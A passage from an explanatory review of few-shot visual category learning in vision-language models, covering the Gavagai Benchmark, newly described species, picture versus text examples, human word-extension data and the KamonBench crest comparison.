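With the fuller instructions, GPT-6.1 Terra must have used the non-members to work out which feature to rely on, because a preference for shape can't explain those higher scores. The researchers combined each member and its test pictures with three different sets of non-members, so that shape mattered in one case, texture in another and pattern in the third. A model that always went by shape would score 1.00 when shape mattered and 0.33 in the other two cases, averaging 0.56. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.94 for shape, 0.91 for texture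 and 0.81 for pattern.

Ogata and colleagues conclude that even strong models have trouble working out which kinds of feature to consider. However, the fuller instructions also said that only one property mattered, which removed a real ambiguity by ruling out combinations. The researchers tested the two hints separately, but only on six models with public weights. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.590 when told only that there was a hidden rule, 0.628 when also told the three kinds of feature, 0.619 when told instead that only one property mattered, and 0.659 with both hints. Gemma 4 31B improved when told the kinds of feature but did worse when given only the hint that one property mattered. Nobody has reported these comparisons for the two commercial models, so most of their improvement could have come from either hint.

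Some models failed because they misread the pictures, and others because they couldn't work out the rule. When correct written descriptions replaced the pictures, InternVL3.5 38B's score rose from 0.617 to 0.959, so its main difficulty was reading the pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B's score rose only from 0.659 to 0.777. It applied rules perfectly when they were stated, but often failed to infer them from the descriptions.

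In some problems, a single non-member differed from the member only in the feature that mattered, which ruled out the other two features. Other problems required combining two non-members, like the squirrel and the camel, and these were particularly hard for Gemma 4 31B. On written problems, it scored 0.954 on the first kind and 0.717 on the second. The commercial models' scores on the two kinds differed by 0.02 or less, though the researchers tested them only on pictures.

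These scores don't show how the models compare with people. Four people checked the generated pictures, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to take the test. People given the bare instructions would face the same ambiguity, so a careful person could fall well short of a perfect score. The alien-figure experiment described earlier avoided part of this problem by showing people all the possible parts in advance.

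### Are newly described species new to a model?

Every feature of the scaly horse has a name, and the models' training data presumably included many examples of horses, scales and patches. The second part of the Gavagai Benchmark uses 297 species, nearly all of them animals, that biologists have described since 2025. Many of these species differ from their relatives in ways that have no everyday name.

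A model sees one picture of the new species and three of other species, then judges new pictures with the bare instructions. The other species may be close relatives from the same genus or distant ones that share only a phylum, such as a turtle when the new species is a frog. The table gives balanced accuracy for each degree of relatedness. BioCLIP 2 and DINOv2 are image networks without a language model, and they answer by comparing similarities.

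| Other species come from | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemma 4 12B | BioCLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same genus | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.639 |
| Same family | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.677 |
| Same order | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| Same class | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.918 |
| Same phylum | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.826 | 0.818 |
| Average | 0.862 | 0.852 | 0.861 | 0.784 | 0.755 |

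The averages overstate how well the models learn new species, because they include easy tasks like telling a frog from a turtle. The most informative row is the one for species of the same genus, where the best models were right only about 76% of the time. Some of those errors may have been unavoidable, because three relatives can't rule out every wrong idea about what distinguishes a species. Without a test of human experts, nobody knows how high a score is possible.

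Gemma 4 12B did as well as the commercial models on the species test, although it scored only 0.610 on the generated animals with the fuller instructions. The species test therefore seems to require less of the reasoning that separated the models in the first part.

Similarities between the photographs may also have helped the models. The example and test pictures of each new species came from the publication that described it, and some showed the same species from another side. Pictures from one publication may share lighting and camera settings, or even show the same specimen. The researchers blacked out the backgrounds and checked that models were not accepting anything that looked like a picture from a scientific paper. That check wouldn't detect a model that matched pictures from one particular paper.

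The species may not have been entirely new to the models. Ogata and colleagues chose recently described species because their names were unlikely to appear in the training data, but they don't report when each model's training data ends. A model trained in 2026 could have processed a species description from early 2025, along with its pictures. Knowing the name would help little, since the prompt never mentions it, but having trained on the pictures might help.

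*Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025) uses stricter selection for its NovelSpecies dataset, which contains 64 species first described after the latest training cut-off of any part of the model under test. The paper says this guarantees that the model has had no earlier exposure to the species, but it guarantees only that they had no formal description during training. Photographs of them could already have been online. The dataset also leaves out species with few public pictures, which could favour animals that people had been photographing for years. *TerraIncognita* (2025) addresses this more directly by using newly taken photographs of rare and possibly undescribed insects, with new ones promised every quarter.

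Even when the photograph is new and the spider species is undescribed, the models have probably learned from many pictures of its relatives which markings tend to vary and how a spider's outline changes with the viewing angle. BioCLIP 2, which trained on pictures of living things, scored higher on average than the general image networks. Training on similar classes can matter more than whether the exact class is new, as with the network that did much worse on dogs after training without any pictures of them.

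An experimenter could measure this by adding species that biologists described decades ago, from the same genera and with photographs of similar quality. If a model did equally well on the old and new species, its score would probably reflect what it had learned about the genera as a whole. A higher score on the old species would suggest that it was recognising them from its training data.

### Examples in pictures and examples in words

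One reason to give a model pictures instead of descriptions is that new species have features without names. Another is that models generalise differently from pictures than from descriptions. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) photographed ten simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, in four colours. They gave three models, all now old, the same examples either as photographs or as phrases like "a red cube".

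In one task, a model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. Answering "dax" meant it went by shape, and "fep" meant it went by colour. In another, it was given three examples of the same shape and colour and had to decide whether objects that matched only in shape or only in colour belonged with them. All three models relied on shape more when they learned from photographs than from text. In a third task, where the models chose the odd one out and there were no invented names, only one of the three followed this pattern.

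Models also gave more weight to whichever feature, shape or colour, the description mentioned first. Allen and colleagues suggest that models use word order as a hint about what is important. If so, describing an example in words adds information about which features matter, because a writer chooses whether and when to mention that a cube is red, while a photograph shows its colour regardless. A model that learns a class well from descriptions may then fail to learn it from pictures.

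The choice of examples also affects how far people extend a word. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed data from 520 adults who had done a version of the "fep" task. After three narrow examples, such as three Dalmatians, people accepted 1.1% of the more distant members of the wider category, such as other kinds of animal. After three different animals, they accepted 77.5%. The narrowing that Xu and Tenenbaum found after three Dalmatians was less reliable in these data, and it disappeared or reversed when the three-example trials came first.

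Vera also tested simple learners that used representations from pretrained image networks and accepted anything within a fixed distance of the average example. No single distance reproduced the whole change in people's answers. The closest learner's acceptance rate rose by 67 percentage points between narrow and broad examples, while people's rose by 76. That gap is about one of the 12 pictures judged, so the spread of the examples seems to explain less of people's behaviour than the raw percentages suggest.

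Those learners had no prompt and no language. Allen and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemini 1.5, varying the colours or shapes of the three examples. The model extended a name to objects of the same shape somewhat more often when the examples had different colours, as a sensible learner should, but its answers were erratic. The trials that Vera analysed are public, so researchers could give them to a current model and compare its answers with those of the 520 adults, picture by picture.

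### People and models learning to read crests

Direct comparisons between people and recent models are rare. *KamonBench* (Sproat and Peluchetti, 2026) includes a small one that uses Japanese family crests. A crest combines a basic motif, such as ivy, with changes that have traditional names. For example, a "demon" leaf has sharpened points, and a "bean" crab is small. A short tutorial explained several motifs, changes and arrangements. Thirty-two people then identified the motif and any changes or special arrangement in ten new crests, and GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same ten.

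GPT 5.4 made three errors, fewer than about 56% of the people made. About 16% of people also made three, and 28% made fewer. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten errors, as many as the least accurate person. All of GPT's errors, and most of those made by people and Claude, were about the changes, such as sharpened leaves.

The gap between people and the best model is much smaller here than in the 2023 test, although the tasks aren't comparable. The result also depends on only ten crests, and newer models have since replaced both models. Most of the people said they knew nothing about crests, including the two who made no errors. Nobody outside the companies can check how many crests the models had seen in training.

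Recognising a "demon" leaf on an unfamiliar plant requires some generalisation, but the tutorial explained the rule in words. In another test, Sproat and Peluchetti gave the models less help. They showed them five labelled crests and asked for full Japanese descriptions of 20 others. GPT 5.4 got one right and Claude Opus 4.7 got none. This test also required naming motifs that were not among the five examples, and people didn't take it.
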